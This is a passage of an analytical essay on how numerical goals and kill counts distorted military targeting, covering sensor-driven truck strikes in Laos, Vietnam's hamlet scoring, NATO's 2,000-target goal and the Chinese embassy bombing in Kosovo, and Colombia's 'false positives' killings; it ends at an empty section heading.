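Aircraft dropped strings of battery-powered sensors beside known roads. Some hung from trees by their parachutes and picked up sound, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibration. Their signals were weak, so aircraft circling day and night relayed them to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, run by an Air Force unit called Task Force Alpha. Two IBM computers there stored the position of every sensor. When sensors along a road went off in sequence, the order gave the direction of whatever was passing and the intervals gave its speed. For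 example, if two sensors a kilometre apart went off four minutes apart, the convoy was moving at 15 kilometres an hour and would reach a ford five kilometres further on in 20 minutes.

When the centre identified a convoy, Task Force Alpha sent a target nomination to the Seventh Air Force, which directed aircraft to the spot. Often a forward air controller, a pilot who finds targets for others, checked the spot first. The centre kept tracking the convoy and sent a new nomination if the convoy survived, so one convoy could produce several. By 1970–71, according to a wartime report by CHECO, an Air Force history project, Task Force Alpha was nominating targets every day, and the Seventh Air Force relied increasingly on its traffic predictions to assign aircraft. In a variant called Commando Bolt, crews bombed predicted coordinates at night. People still approved the strikes, as they do with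 present-day target generators.

Thayer reports what happened to the nominations of the first four months.

| December 1967 to March 1968 | Number |
|---|---|
| Targets nominated | 4,665 |
| Nominations that aircraft investigated | 2,557 |
| Nominations that pilots confirmed | 547 |
| Confirmed targets that aircraft attacked | 282 |
| Trucks reported destroyed or damaged | 385 |

An unconfirmed nomination could still be valid. Bad weather or another strike stopped some pilots from searching, and those who did search found trucks 547 times out of 1,990. In the other cases, the convoy may have hidden, left or never existed. The system's developers thought 70 per cent or more of the nominations were valid, while an analysis by the US headquarters in Saigon suggested 60 per cent, which the Pentagon analysts found more reasonable.

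The analysts wrote in April 1968 that the four controller aircraft working over the area at night already found more trucks than pilots could destroy, so a shortage of targets was not the main problem. Sensor nominations accounted for only 13 per cent of the trucks that pilots claimed there.

The analysts and Pacific Command disagreed even about the system's efficiency. The analysts first credited it with 0.82 trucks per attack sortie, against 0.04 for all attack sorties in Laos earlier in 1967. Pacific Command objected that most of those earlier sorties had gone after roads, guns and depots. Among sorties that attacked vehicles, the older methods also got about 0.8. In the sensor area itself, pilots who had found their own trucks hit 1.23 per sortie in December, against 0.75 for those directed by the sensors. The analysts answered that this left out every sortie that had looked for trucks,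 failed to find any and bombed something else. Finding trucks was the hard part, and that was the sensors' purpose. The reply is fair, but it does not settle how good the sensors were, because the pilots may have taken the easiest targets for themselves.

### More trucks destroyed than could have existed

The number of trucks destroyed or damaged became the campaign's main measure of success. In *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official historian, Nalty (2005), reports that the service claimed 46,000 over four dry seasons, including more than 19,000 in 1970–71. Senate staff noted that the latest annual total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed North Vietnam owned.

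Intelligence agencies in Washington counted only 75 per cent of the trucks that pilots reported destroyed and 25 per cent of those reported damaged, so a claim of 100 destroyed and 40 damaged became 85 losses. The CIA's *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972) gives the resulting loss figures for 1965–71 alongside estimates of imports and stocks.

| North Vietnamese trucks, 1965–71 | Number |
|---|---|
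| Reported destroyed | 54,319 |
| Reported damaged | 26,816 |
| Losses after the discount | about 47,500 |
| Imports | 36,400 |
| Stock in the early years | 10,000–12,000 |
| Stock at the end | 18,000–23,000 |

If North Vietnam started with about 11,000 trucks, imported 36,400 and ended with about 20,000, it lost roughly 27,000 from all causes, including accidents and wear. Taking the extremes of both ranges gives 23,000 to 30,000. The discounted figure could be right only if North Vietnam imported at least 17,000 more trucks than the agencies knew about. The CIA acknowledges that its import data may be too low, and it knew little about deliveries from China. The gap is therefore good evidence that the claims were exaggerated, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

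Much of the gap came from the counting rules. "Destroyed or damaged" included trucks that mechanics could repair, and a truck damaged in January could be counted again in March. The discount was a fixed percentage, like the percentage that headquarters in Saigon added to the body count, so if pilots doubled their claims, the estimate of losses doubled too. Nalty writes that analysts had little besides lists of explosions to help them check the damage. The rules for counting imported trucks could also mislead. The Defense Intelligence Agency subtracted losses promptly but added imports only when it had hard evidence, which usually took months. By June 1968 this method made the North Vietnamese fleet appear to have shrunk from 10,500 trucks to 6,500 in half a year.

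The Air Force historian Eduard Mark, quoted by the Air & Space Forces Association, found that the truck losses claimed in Laos roughly matched North Vietnam's truck imports, and he thought it unreasonable to dismiss the claims outright. But if losses had matched imports, the fleet would have stayed the same size, and the CIA believed it had nearly doubled.

### Fooling the sensors

The North Vietnamese soon learned what the sensors were. One of their generals said that they could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object fell more slowly. They then hunted for the sensors and destroyed them, avoided them or played recordings of truck engines near them. They also drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees. This was adversarial failure of the kind that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, but much of the noise in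 the data was not deliberate, since wind, thunder and frogs also set off the seismic sensors.

Fake convoys wasted nominations, and real ones could go undetected on unmapped roads. The trail may have had 12,000 miles of roads and paths, and the Air Force could place sensors only beside those it knew. When North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks in March 1972, Air Force commanders asked how they had missed the build-up. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force operations analyst, replied that the sensors had covered only the known roads that vehicles could use. When a sensor detected nothing, traffic could have stopped or moved to another road.

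Nalty also argues that the campaign attacked the wrong targets. The Soviet Union, China and other allies replaced the trucks, while killing troops on their way south would have hurt North Vietnam directly. The campaign gave comparable emphasis to attacking troops only briefly, near the end. Thomas Thayer thought that the bombing probably did limit the fighting in the South, but only at a high level. By his estimate, about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports started down the trail and more than two thirds of that arrived. Colonel Herman Gilster, a wartime Air Force analyst, judged the bombing more favourably. He calculated that the cargo getting through fell sharply in the last campaigns, and suggested that North Vietnam may have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South would soon have been too low to fight with. Thayer and Gilster both considered how much cargo got through, which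 the number of burnt trucks does not measure.

### Rivalry, bad assessment or honest error

Competition for money is an obvious possible explanation for the inflated counts. The Air Force received more than half of wartime appropriations, and it could cite sorties flown and trucks destroyed as results. But the evidence for this explanation is only circumstantial, and some evidence counts against it. The Air Force had opposed McNamara's barrier from the start. Major General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's own head of operations, doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had killed "a single truck". Stricter criteria also reduced the 1970–71 claim, but only by about 1,500 trucks, or less than 8 per cent.

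Poor damage assessment explains more of the overcount. Crews attacked at night, over jungle and under fire. When they bombed on sensor data alone, they used weapons that cover a wide area because nobody had seen the trucks. But uncertainty alone should produce undercounts as well as overcounts, since some trucks must have burned where no pilot could see them. For the total to run high year after year, people had to keep choosing the higher count when they were unsure.

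Officials could report inflated truck counts in good faith. In November 1967 the US ambassador to Laos, William Sullivan, who had no sortie budget to defend, reported that the month's total would probably exceed 600 trucks destroyed and that practically none of the dry-season cargo was getting as far south as Route 9. His cable survives in the CIA's *Comments on Ambassador Sullivan's Cable on Air Operation in Laos, November 1967* (1967). Two months later pilots sighted some 6,700 trucks in southern Laos, almost five times the monthly average for 1967, and the Tet Offensive began. Bad assessment probably made a high count possible, and the demand for truck kills left few people with a reason to lower it. Budget rivalry may also have contributed.

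### A score for every hamlet

The United States dropped four times as many tons of bombs on South Vietnam, the country it was defending, as on the North. Corps commanders planned most strikes in the South in advance from a quota of sorties, not in response to fresh intelligence. Before 1968, Dell and Querubin write, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before they could assign a sortie. As the air war accelerated, the military cut down this check on targets so that planners could assign sorties in large numbers. This is better evidence that volume changed targeting than the story of the partial loads.

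Planners considered a hamlet's security score, among other things. The Hamlet Evaluation System at first relied on the judgement of American advisers. From July 1969, a revised version computed the score from 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started with five equally likely grades, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), and used Bayes's rule to update their probabilities with each answer. It then assigned the grades points, from five for an A to one for an E, averaged the points weighted by probability, and rounded the result to a whole number.

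Suppose the answers in one group give a hamlet a 58 per cent chance of being an A, 33 per cent of being a B and 9 per cent of being a C. Its average is 4.49, which rounds down to a B. A neighbour with chances of 61, 29 and 10 per cent averages 4.51 and gets an A. The computer then combined the rounded grades two or three at a time. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. If both hamlets have an A in the other group, the first therefore ends up with a B and the second with an A, and planners saw only that final letter.

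The probabilities used to rate hamlets were partly guesswork. Designers had asked officers in the field how likely each answer would be in a secure or insecure hamlet. The replies varied widely and, according to a 2016 draft of the study, often did not sum to one. Two almost identical hamlets could therefore fall on either side of a cutoff that meant very little, and planners would treat them differently.

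Dell and Querubin rebuilt the unrounded scores from computer tapes and archived documents and compared hamlets just above and just below the lines. In the quarter after scoring, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a line, against an average of 28 per cent. The two groups had been alike before scoring. During a trial in 1969, planners did not receive the computer's scores, and falling below a line made no difference to the bombing. The score also had no immediate effect on where ground troops or naval forces operated. The bombing is therefore the most likely cause of any later differences between the two groups.

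The study estimates the effect of bombing by dividing the difference in outcomes across the line by the difference in bombing. For the chance that a hamlet belonged to a high-security group in the next quarter, the estimate is −0.67. This implies that hamlets just below a line were about 3.6 percentage points less likely to be secure (0.67 × 5.4), and that going from no strikes to the average rate of 28 per cent would lower the chance by 19 points (0.67 × 28). The table gives similar estimates for the whole period until US withdrawal.

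| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 points |
| Armed Viet Cong presence | 19% | +15 points |
| Attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| People taking part in civic organisations | 29% | −13 points |

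Bombing also made the Viet Cong's political branch 25 points more likely to be active and reduced access to primary school by 16 points. Village guerrillas were local people, so fighters moving in from elsewhere do not fully explain the increase, and nearby villages showed no offsetting improvement. Some American strategists had hoped bombing would drive villagers into government-held towns, but the study finds at most limited migration.

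Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made more bombing likely. Planners who took the low score at face value would see an insecure hamlet that needed attention, but the letter grade didn't show that their own aircraft had helped make it insecure.

These results apply to hamlets that aircraft bombed because of a marginal score, not to places where planners had good intelligence about an important target. About four fifths of the hamlets were near the two upper lines, so the study provides little evidence about the most insecure places. Many of the outcomes come from the same questionnaires as the scores, and advisers might have slanted their answers, although military records and opinion surveys support the same conclusions. The score also measured security rather than output. The study tests whether the bombing served its objective, and finds that near populated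 places it had the opposite effect.

The study's second comparison bears more directly on how counting affects soldiers. The Army judged itself by enemy dead, ammunition fired and days that battalions spent on operations. The Marines preferred to measure their pacification work, which included placing small units in villages and building schools and clinics. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary between the northernmost region, which the Marines commanded, and the Army's region to the south. Viet Cong attacks had been about equally common on both sides before the Marines arrived. Afterwards, hamlets on the Marine side suffered fewer attacks, were less likely to have armed Viet Cong present and had better schooling and health care, though the Viet Cong's political branch was about as active on both sides. The two services also differed in doctrine and in how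 long officers stayed with combat units, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their choice of measures.

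## Kosovo, 1999: a goal of 2,000 targets

The counts in Indochina mostly recorded what forces had already done, but in the spring of 1999 Wesley Clark, the American general who was NATO's supreme commander in Europe, set his staff a goal of finding 2,000 targets. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. The campaign, Operation Allied Force, lasted 78 days, from 24 March to 9 June. By its third week the objective was to get the Serbian forces out of Kosovo and the refugees home.

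### Why NATO ran short

NATO's leaders hoped that Milosevic would give in quickly. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, reports that NATO planned for two or three days of strikes on about 50 targets. Air planners had briefed Clark on at least 120 targets over the previous autumn and winter, but he submitted only 51 for approval, according to *Wesley Clark's War* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

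Instead, his forces stepped up the expulsions. At the end of the first week Clark had only 100 approved targets. New ones came slowly because a proposal could take two weeks to pass through American and NATO channels, and the alliance's 19 members had to agree. The Dutch government, for example, would not approve an attack on Milosevic's palace because there was a Rembrandt inside.

Meanwhile, the aircraft kept flying, and by the end of the first month as many as 80 per cent of strikes were going to fixed targets that NATO had already hit at least once. Some of these repeat strikes made sense, because Serbian crews repaired damage quickly and a large site has many aimpoints. The repeat strikes added to the sortie total, but Lambeth thinks most had no practical effect, and he attributes them partly to Clark's wish to keep bombs falling. Aircrews complained of risking their lives to "turn bricks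 into powder".

### From 5,000 to 2,000

NATO's governing council then allowed Clark to attack certain classes of target on his own authority, including air defences, command posts and troops in the field. The United States, Britain and France still reviewed politically sensitive targets. With this wider permission, Clark asked his staff for 5,000 candidate targets. The planners convinced him that Serbia did not contain that many legitimate aimpoints, so he lowered the goal to 2,000, which some of them mocked as "T2K". When his operators asked him for targets, he reportedly told them that developing targets was their job.

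Clark wrote in his memoirs that he had wanted a round number big enough to end the daily argument over how many targets governments would approve. By this account, the number was not an estimate of how much damage would make Milosevic yield.

Whether the goal of 2,000 was unreasonable depends on what counted as a target. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air operation, said that he and his planners had found between 250 and 300 "valid, solid military targets". A goal of 2,000 such sites was about seven times too high, but 300 sites with six or seven aimpoints each would have met a goal of 2,000 aimpoints. Lambeth uses both terms to describe Clark's demand. NATO's master target file grew from 169 targets on the eve of the bombing to 976 by the end, so if the goal referred to entries in that file, the staff got less than halfway.

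Lambeth writes that the goal soon led NATO to target things with no connection to Yugoslavia's military capability. He quotes the military analyst William Arkin, who described a "mechanical process of meticulous selection with little true military justification". NATO sometimes chose a site mainly because the aimpoint was a safe distance from homes. One officer said the staff had chosen targets only because someone had approved them. Another said NATO threw bombs around, "hoping that objectives would materialize".

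If these officers were right, validation had become much weaker at checking targets against the commander's objectives than at assessing the risk to civilians. Analysts calculated how far a blast would throw broken glass and at what distance the glass could still pierce skin, and they sorted prospective targets into four tiers of risk. But the officers said nobody had given them clear objectives to check a target against.

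The goal was only one cause of this. Governments approved targets slowly and in no useful order, so planners could not attack a whole system, such as the fuel supply, at once. An officer who joined the air operations centre midway through the campaign learned on arrival that there was no plan. Much of the criticism comes from unnamed officers, and Lambeth's passage on the goal does not identify any of the irrelevant objects. He also writes that planners began serious, methodical target development only at this point, so the demand for more targets may have done some good.

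But it did not remove the main obstacle. The director of the air operations centre said his staff had 850 or 900 targets but no authority to hit them. Between the 55th and 65th days, planners were submitting the same targets two or three nights in a row. As with the sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, finding more targets helped little when the next stage could not handle those already found.

### How the Chinese embassy became a target

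On the night of 7 May an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Lambeth reports that four people died and 26 embassy staff were hospitalised, though most accounts give three dead. The crew had orders to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away.

CIA director George Tenet and deputy defense secretary John Hamre explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. According to Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, the military command let it be known in March that it was looking for targets. The CIA usually advised on what kinds of target mattered and commented on targets others had chosen. This time its officers put together a complete nomination with coordinates, the first the agency had prepared on its own and its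 only nomination of the war.

According to Lambeth, the unit responsible was the Counter-Proliferation Division, which had no particular expertise in either Yugoslavia or targeting. The CIA also had a Balkan Task Force, but the agency's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999) records that the task force only followed an electronic discussion of the nomination and had no special knowledge that would have exposed the mistake.

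The officers had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April one of them consulted three maps, dated 1989, 1996 and 1997. None marked the directorate or showed the embassy in its current location. The officer then used intersection and resection, techniques soldiers learn for working out a position from known points. The officer apparently estimated where number 2 should be from the house numbers on parallel streets. These techniques give only an approximate location, and in this case they led to the embassy.

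Staff next checked for protected buildings near those coordinates but did not find the embassy. It had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had it at the old site, some four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had updated the databases. Satellite images showed no flag or seal.

The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The agency sent the package to the Pentagon and to the US European Command at the same time. Hamre told the committee that a review should have taken place in Washington but did not. Reviewers elsewhere compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database, a check that Tenet called circular. They were more careful about the surroundings, and scheduled the strike for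 midnight because a nearby athletic facility would be empty then.

One intelligence officer who did not work on targeting nearly caught the mistake. He heard of the nomination by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his memory, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he got back on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. He couldn't reach his first contact, and a second officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way. The officers in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters. He did not suspect that it was an embassy, and no senior manager heard about his doubts.

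Many people, especially in China, concluded that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose, partly because the bombs hit the section that housed the defence attaché and the intelligence staff. Lambeth argues that the damage to relations with China far outweighed any military benefit, and that Washington could not have kept such a plan secret. Tenet and Hamre said they had found no evidence that anyone knew the building was the embassy. If they are right, the bombing was a mistake whose cause still needs explaining.

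### What the goal can and cannot explain

Lambeth writes, without giving a source, that the error occurred "in considerable part" because Clark was pressing planners for 2,000 targets. Tenet named three failures: a bad method of locating the building, databases without the embassy's new address, and reviews that caught neither error. He told the committee that the CIA would not use time pressure as an excuse. He had written almost the same thing to staff on 14 May, in a message the CIA (1999) later released, and had added that the investigation was still under way. He was accepting responsibility before he had established whether pressure had played a part. When a committee member asked whether there had been pressure to nominate more targets, Hamre answered yes.

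That pressure explains why the CIA, which usually left target packages to others, was nominating targets at all. If the military had not been short of targets, the Counter-Proliferation Division would probably not have nominated anything, and this mistake would not have happened. The agency's one nomination was wrong. A single case can't establish an error rate, but it illustrates the risk of meeting a shortage by bringing in people without experience.

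However, the shortage of targets was distinct from the numerical goal, and the CIA probably began searching for targets before the goal existed. Tenet dates the search to March, while Clark demanded 2,000 targets after the first week of bombing, which ended on 30 March. The goal may have added to the pressure in April, when the officers were preparing the nomination, but neither Lambeth nor Tenet cites an order that connects the goal to the nomination.

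The goal also doesn't explain why the officer picked the wrong building. Someone without a quota could have used the same method and made the same mistake, and the databases had been wrong since 1996. About three weeks passed between the map work and the strike, and the CIA held three meetings, so haste doesn't obviously explain why nobody asked how the officer had found the address. Tenet said that people in the intelligence agencies saw database work as unrewarding and unappreciated, and that managers often cut it first when resources were tight. The databases existed to catalogue targets, so an embassy's new address had low priority. Here too an institution neglected work it didn't reward, but the neglect began years before Clark set his goal.

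Hamre's written testimony, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999), classified the 30 known cases of unintended damage by cause. He called the embassy the only target, out of more than 900 that NATO attacked, that staff had misidentified during target development. If the goal had made staff careless about locations in general, more such errors should have come to light.

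| Cause of unintended damage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Bombs hit the right target but also killed civilians | 10 |
| Human error identified the wrong target | 3 |
| Equipment failed | 2 |
| Human or mechanical error, not yet determined | 14 |
| Staff located the target in the wrong building (the embassy) | 1 |

This is fairly good evidence against a general collapse in accuracy, but it is not conclusive, because Hamre's department was reviewing its own work and nearly half the cases were unresolved. Human Rights Watch, which sent inspectors to the sites, later identified 90 incidents. A mistaken strike on an ordinary warehouse might also have gone unnoticed, unlike the bombing of an embassy.

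Hamre's figures also have a more basic limitation, because they cover only whether staff and aircrews hit what they meant to hit. A strike on a correctly located factory would count as a success even if the factory had no bearing on the war, which was the kind of error the planners associated with T2K. Hamre also concluded that it was not too easy to put something on the target list, because the directorate was a legitimate target. That argument concerns one organisation's relevance to the war and leaves the planners' complaint about other targets unanswered. Tenet acknowledged in the same hearing that the CIA had no procedural guidelines for its officers involved in targeting.

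The strike also disrupted moves to negotiate an end to the war and led political leaders to stop all bombing in Belgrade for two weeks. Short thought the most useful targets were in and around the city.

### Whether more targets moved Milosevic

Milosevic accepted NATO's terms on 3 June. *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001), another RAND study for the US Air Force, concludes that he did so mainly because he feared much heavier bombing if he refused. Russia, which he had expected to support him, had just endorsed NATO's main demands. Serbian leaders believed they faced an ultimatum and that, if they rejected it, NATO would destroy the country's remaining bridges, power stations, telephone systems and factories.

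Hosmer finds that the attacks already made on infrastructure used by both civilians and the military had turned the public and Milosevic's associates towards a settlement. NATO used the vast majority of its weapons on purely military targets, but those attacks probably produced little of the pressure to settle.

These findings partly support Clark's push for a longer list. Many of the later targets were refineries, bridges and factories, and Hosmer lists the escalating pattern of attacks among the reasons Serbian leaders found the threat of worse bombing credible. Bombing the same 100 sites again would hardly have had that effect. Expanding the list could therefore have added pressure even if many of the individual targets were unimportant.

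But the number of targets was a poor measure of the pressure they created. On 3 May aircraft attacked five transformer yards with bombs that scattered conductive threads, cutting off power to 70 per cent of the country. Those five yards would have been 0.25 per cent of a list of 2,000 targets. Workers restarted the equipment within about 15 hours, but three nights of heavier attacks on the grid, starting on 24 May, blacked out 80 per cent of Serbia and left millions of people without electricity or water. Attacks like these put pressure on the government by making life harder for civilians, and a count of targets does not include that harm.

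Hosmer's explanation relies heavily on what Milosevic and people close to him said. A leader who has just given way has a motive to say he did it to save his people from destruction. The Air Force, which commissioned both RAND studies, also had an interest in concluding that bombing worked. Lambeth agrees that bombing was decisive but gives some weight to other pressures, including the loss of Russian support, Milosevic's indictment for war crimes and the possibility of a ground invasion.

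### How many tanks?

Clark's first priority was the Serbian forces in Kosovo. *Short's View of the Air Campaign*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Short considered them a strategic dead end. Clark had a serious argument, because these forces were carrying out the expulsions, and Lambeth thinks the campaign would have lost credibility with NATO's governments if it had ignored them. Short objected that ten sorties against Belgrade would all hit useful targets, while ten over Kosovo might find one tank or none. Crews who found nothing would bomb a "dump target", such as a barracks the troops had left two weeks earlier, and their sorties would count the same as those against Belgrade.

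After the war, the Pentagon announced large Serbian losses. In May 2000, *Newsweek* published much lower figures from what it described as a suppressed Air Force report. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* gives both sets of figures.

| Equipment in Kosovo | Pentagon's claim of losses | Verified losses in the report *Newsweek* obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | around 120 | 14 |
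| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 18 |
| Artillery pieces and mortars | up to 450 | 20 |

The lower figures came from investigators who searched Kosovo for physical evidence. They are best read as a minimum, since Serbian troops could have taken damaged equipment with them. The higher figures may be too high, because a pilot who reports a hit cannot always tell whether the vehicle was real or whether mechanics could repair it.

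Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* defends NATO's method of counting. After the war, Clark had a team of 200 people review the pilots' claims. Pilots had flown about 3,000 strike sorties over Kosovo and reported hits on mobile targets in just under 2,000 cases, few enough for the team to check each mission report against other intelligence. That is much better than accepting pilots' word, although outsiders could not examine the classified sources. The team also had to reconstruct much of what had happened because the air operations centre had kept no daily count of confirmed hits on mobile targets.

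The dispute matters for judging how well aircraft can find hidden vehicles, but less for explaining the outcome of the war. Hosmer points out that even if every vehicle and gun on NATO's list of successful hits had been damaged beyond repair, Yugoslavia would have lost a small percentage of what it owned. Serbian units had to disperse and hide, which would have made it harder to resist an invasion, but they could still expel Albanians and fight the Kosovo Liberation Army, the Albanian guerrilla force. Serbian officials who later discussed why they had given in did not mention the army's losses as a major reason.

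## Colombia: soldiers rewarded for kills

The evidence that Clark's goal changed NATO's target list comes mostly from officers' complaints. The evidence from Colombia is better because the army rewarded kills heavily in some years and not in others, and some commanders had more to gain from kills than others. Economists could therefore compare both years and places.

The government had been fighting two left-wing guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN, for decades when Álvaro Uribe won the presidency in 2002. His Democratic Security policy was meant to extend the state's control over the country. The armed forces grew from about 160,000 people to about 430,000 by the end of the decade, and soldiers came under pressure to show results.

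### What a kill was worth

*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes rewards that began informally soon after Uribe took office. It quotes a Human Rights Watch report that lists leave, promotions, medals and training courses among the rewards for combat kills. One soldier told a UN investigator that a killing earned 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to earn it before important holidays.

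A secret order, Directive 29 of November 2005, set out payments for killing or capturing members of illegal groups and for seizing weapons. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some were paid. It capped rewards for top leaders at 15 but set no limit for the rank and file, so it rewarded volume. No superior had to authorise an operation beforehand, and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence produced afterwards.

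Commanders also competed. Colonel Borja, who led a special unit in the army's 11th Brigade, confessed to 57 murders. He said the brigade's commander, Colonel Peña, set goals for kills, wanted to top the army's ranking of brigades and moved out officers who missed their quota.

Soldiers and their civilian accomplices lured poor or mentally ill people to remote places, often with offers of work, then shot them and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives". Some soldiers staged the scenes carelessly. Photographs show one dead man with his boots on the wrong feet and another with a gun's magazine inside his boot.

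### Counting the victims

In 2021, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP, its Spanish initials), a tribunal created under the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, put the number of victims for 2002–2008 at 6,402. Several other figures are now in use, and they measure different things.

| Count | Years | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| JEP's tally, published in 2021 | 2002–2008 | 6,402 |
| Victims JEP had identified by name by November 2026 | 1990–2016 | 7,961 |
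| Deaths whose time, place and manner JEP has established | 2002–2008 | 2,702 |
| Deaths in the data of Acemoglu and colleagues | 2000–2010 | 1,181 |

El País' *JEP advierte que habría 21.000 casos adicionales de falsos positivos* (2026) reports that the tribunal raised its count of victims from 6,402 to 7,837 in April 2026, and El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026) reports that it added another 124 in November. But the newer totals cover 27 years instead of seven. Sur's *‘Falsos positivos’, crímenes de Estado* quotes the tribunal as saying that 78 per cent of all recorded victims died in the Uribe-era period. If the 6,402 victims are that 78 per cent, the total for all years was already about 8,200, so the new figure does not show that the old one was too low. The tribunal has also warned that there may be 21,000 further cases with unidentified victims.

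The figure of 2,702 comes from a decision of 19 November 2026, which Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) summarises. It includes only deaths whose circumstances the judges could establish, so it is not a downward revision. The killings peaked in 2007, with 856 deaths. The tribunal found that between 2005 and 2008 a de facto policy made combat kills the main indicator of success, and that this spread the murders nationwide. It attributed the earlier killings to several causes, including pressure for results, collusion with paramilitaries, and hostility towards people soldiers associated with the guerrillas.

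The same decision accused ten retired generals, including the former army commander Mario Montoya, of being among those most responsible, but did not convict them. The tribunal called on seven of the generals to acknowledge responsibility and referred the other three, who had repeatedly refused to do so, to its prosecutors.

The tribunal has convicted lower-ranking soldiers. In September 2025 it imposed eight years of non-prison sanctions on 12 former members of the La Popa battalion, according to Audible's *¿Qué otras órdenes emitió el Tribunal para la Paz?* (2026). El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026) reports that the judgment became final in July 2026. The battalion's former commander, Colonel Juan Carlos Figueroa, received six years and three months in detention in October, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del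 Batallón La Popa de Valledupar* (2026). In November the tribunal gave five former soldiers restorative sentences for 35 killings in Dabeiba, according to The Rio Times' *Colombia Peace Court Sentences 5 Ex-Soldiers* (2026).

Soldiers who confess to the tribunal can expect lighter treatment, and they have a reason to blame orders from above. The judges therefore compared the testimony with the army's operational, intelligence and command records.

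### A model of real and faked kills

Acemoglu and colleagues begin with a model of an officer who can put effort into killing real guerrillas, a, or into faking kills, b. In a simplified version, superiors see a + αb. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily a faked kill passes as real, so it is high where courts are weak. The reward per counted kill, r, is larger when incentives are stronger or when the officer cares more about promotion. Each kind of effort becomes harder as the officer does more of it, at rates c and d. The officer then maximises

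r(a + αb) − ½(ca² + db²)

The solution is a = r/c and b = αr/d. Doubling the reward r doubles both kinds of effort, while halving α halves only the effort spent on faking.

The full model also allows for civilians killed by accident in real operations, so the economists can tell accidents from murder. If the civilian deaths were accidents, weak courts would make real operations more rewarding by letting officers count those civilians as guerrillas, and deaths of real guerrillas should also rise more where courts are weak. If soldiers were murdering people to raise the count, only the false positives would need to rise more there.

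### Colonels, generals and courts

The study covers 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. Its figures for killings come from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that collects reports from newspapers and from clergy, who work even in remote areas. The table gives averages per municipality per year, except in the last row.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive incidents | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
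| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Real fighters killed by government forces | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Guerrilla attacks | 0.957 | 0.325 | 0.220 |
| Average share of brigades under colonels | 11% | 22% | 44% |

False-positive incidents became 13 times as common, while deaths of real fighters fell by almost a third. But the defence ministry reported rising guerrilla deaths over much of the same period. Official figures for 2002–2007 add up to more than 50,000 guerrillas killed, captured or demobilised, although estimates put their strength at around 15,000.

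But much else changed after 2002. The army expanded, and the guerrillas withdrew to more remote areas. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore asked whether false positives rose more in places where their model predicted a stronger response.

As the army grew, it created brigades faster than it could produce generals, so it put colonels in charge of some of them. Promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, and a colonel commanding a brigade could hope to earn it through results. The economists measured the weakness of local courts by the share of all complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff. They then compared changes within each municipality, controlling for national year-to-year changes and for differences in population, poverty, terrain, coca growing and earlier violence.

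False positives rose more under colonels and more where courts were weak. The estimate for courts is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the estimate for colonels is only about twice its standard error. Deaths of real fighters did not rise more where courts were weak, which counts against the idea that the civilians died by accident. The study shows the size of the effects by calculating what would have happened if generals had led every brigade, or if every municipality had courts as good as the best.

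| Hypothetical change | Civilians murdered (1,181 observed) | Real fighters killed (8,373 observed) |
|---|---|---|
| Generals lead every brigade | 72 fewer (−6%) | 165 fewer (−2%) |
| Every municipality has the best courts | 112 fewer (−9%) | 128 more (+2%) |

These effects are modest compared with the thirteenfold rise. Comparing places cannot capture any effect the rewards had everywhere at once, because adjusting for national swings removes it. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that this nationwide effect was much larger, but the only evidence for its size is the rise and fall in the first table.

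### How far the study shows cause and effect

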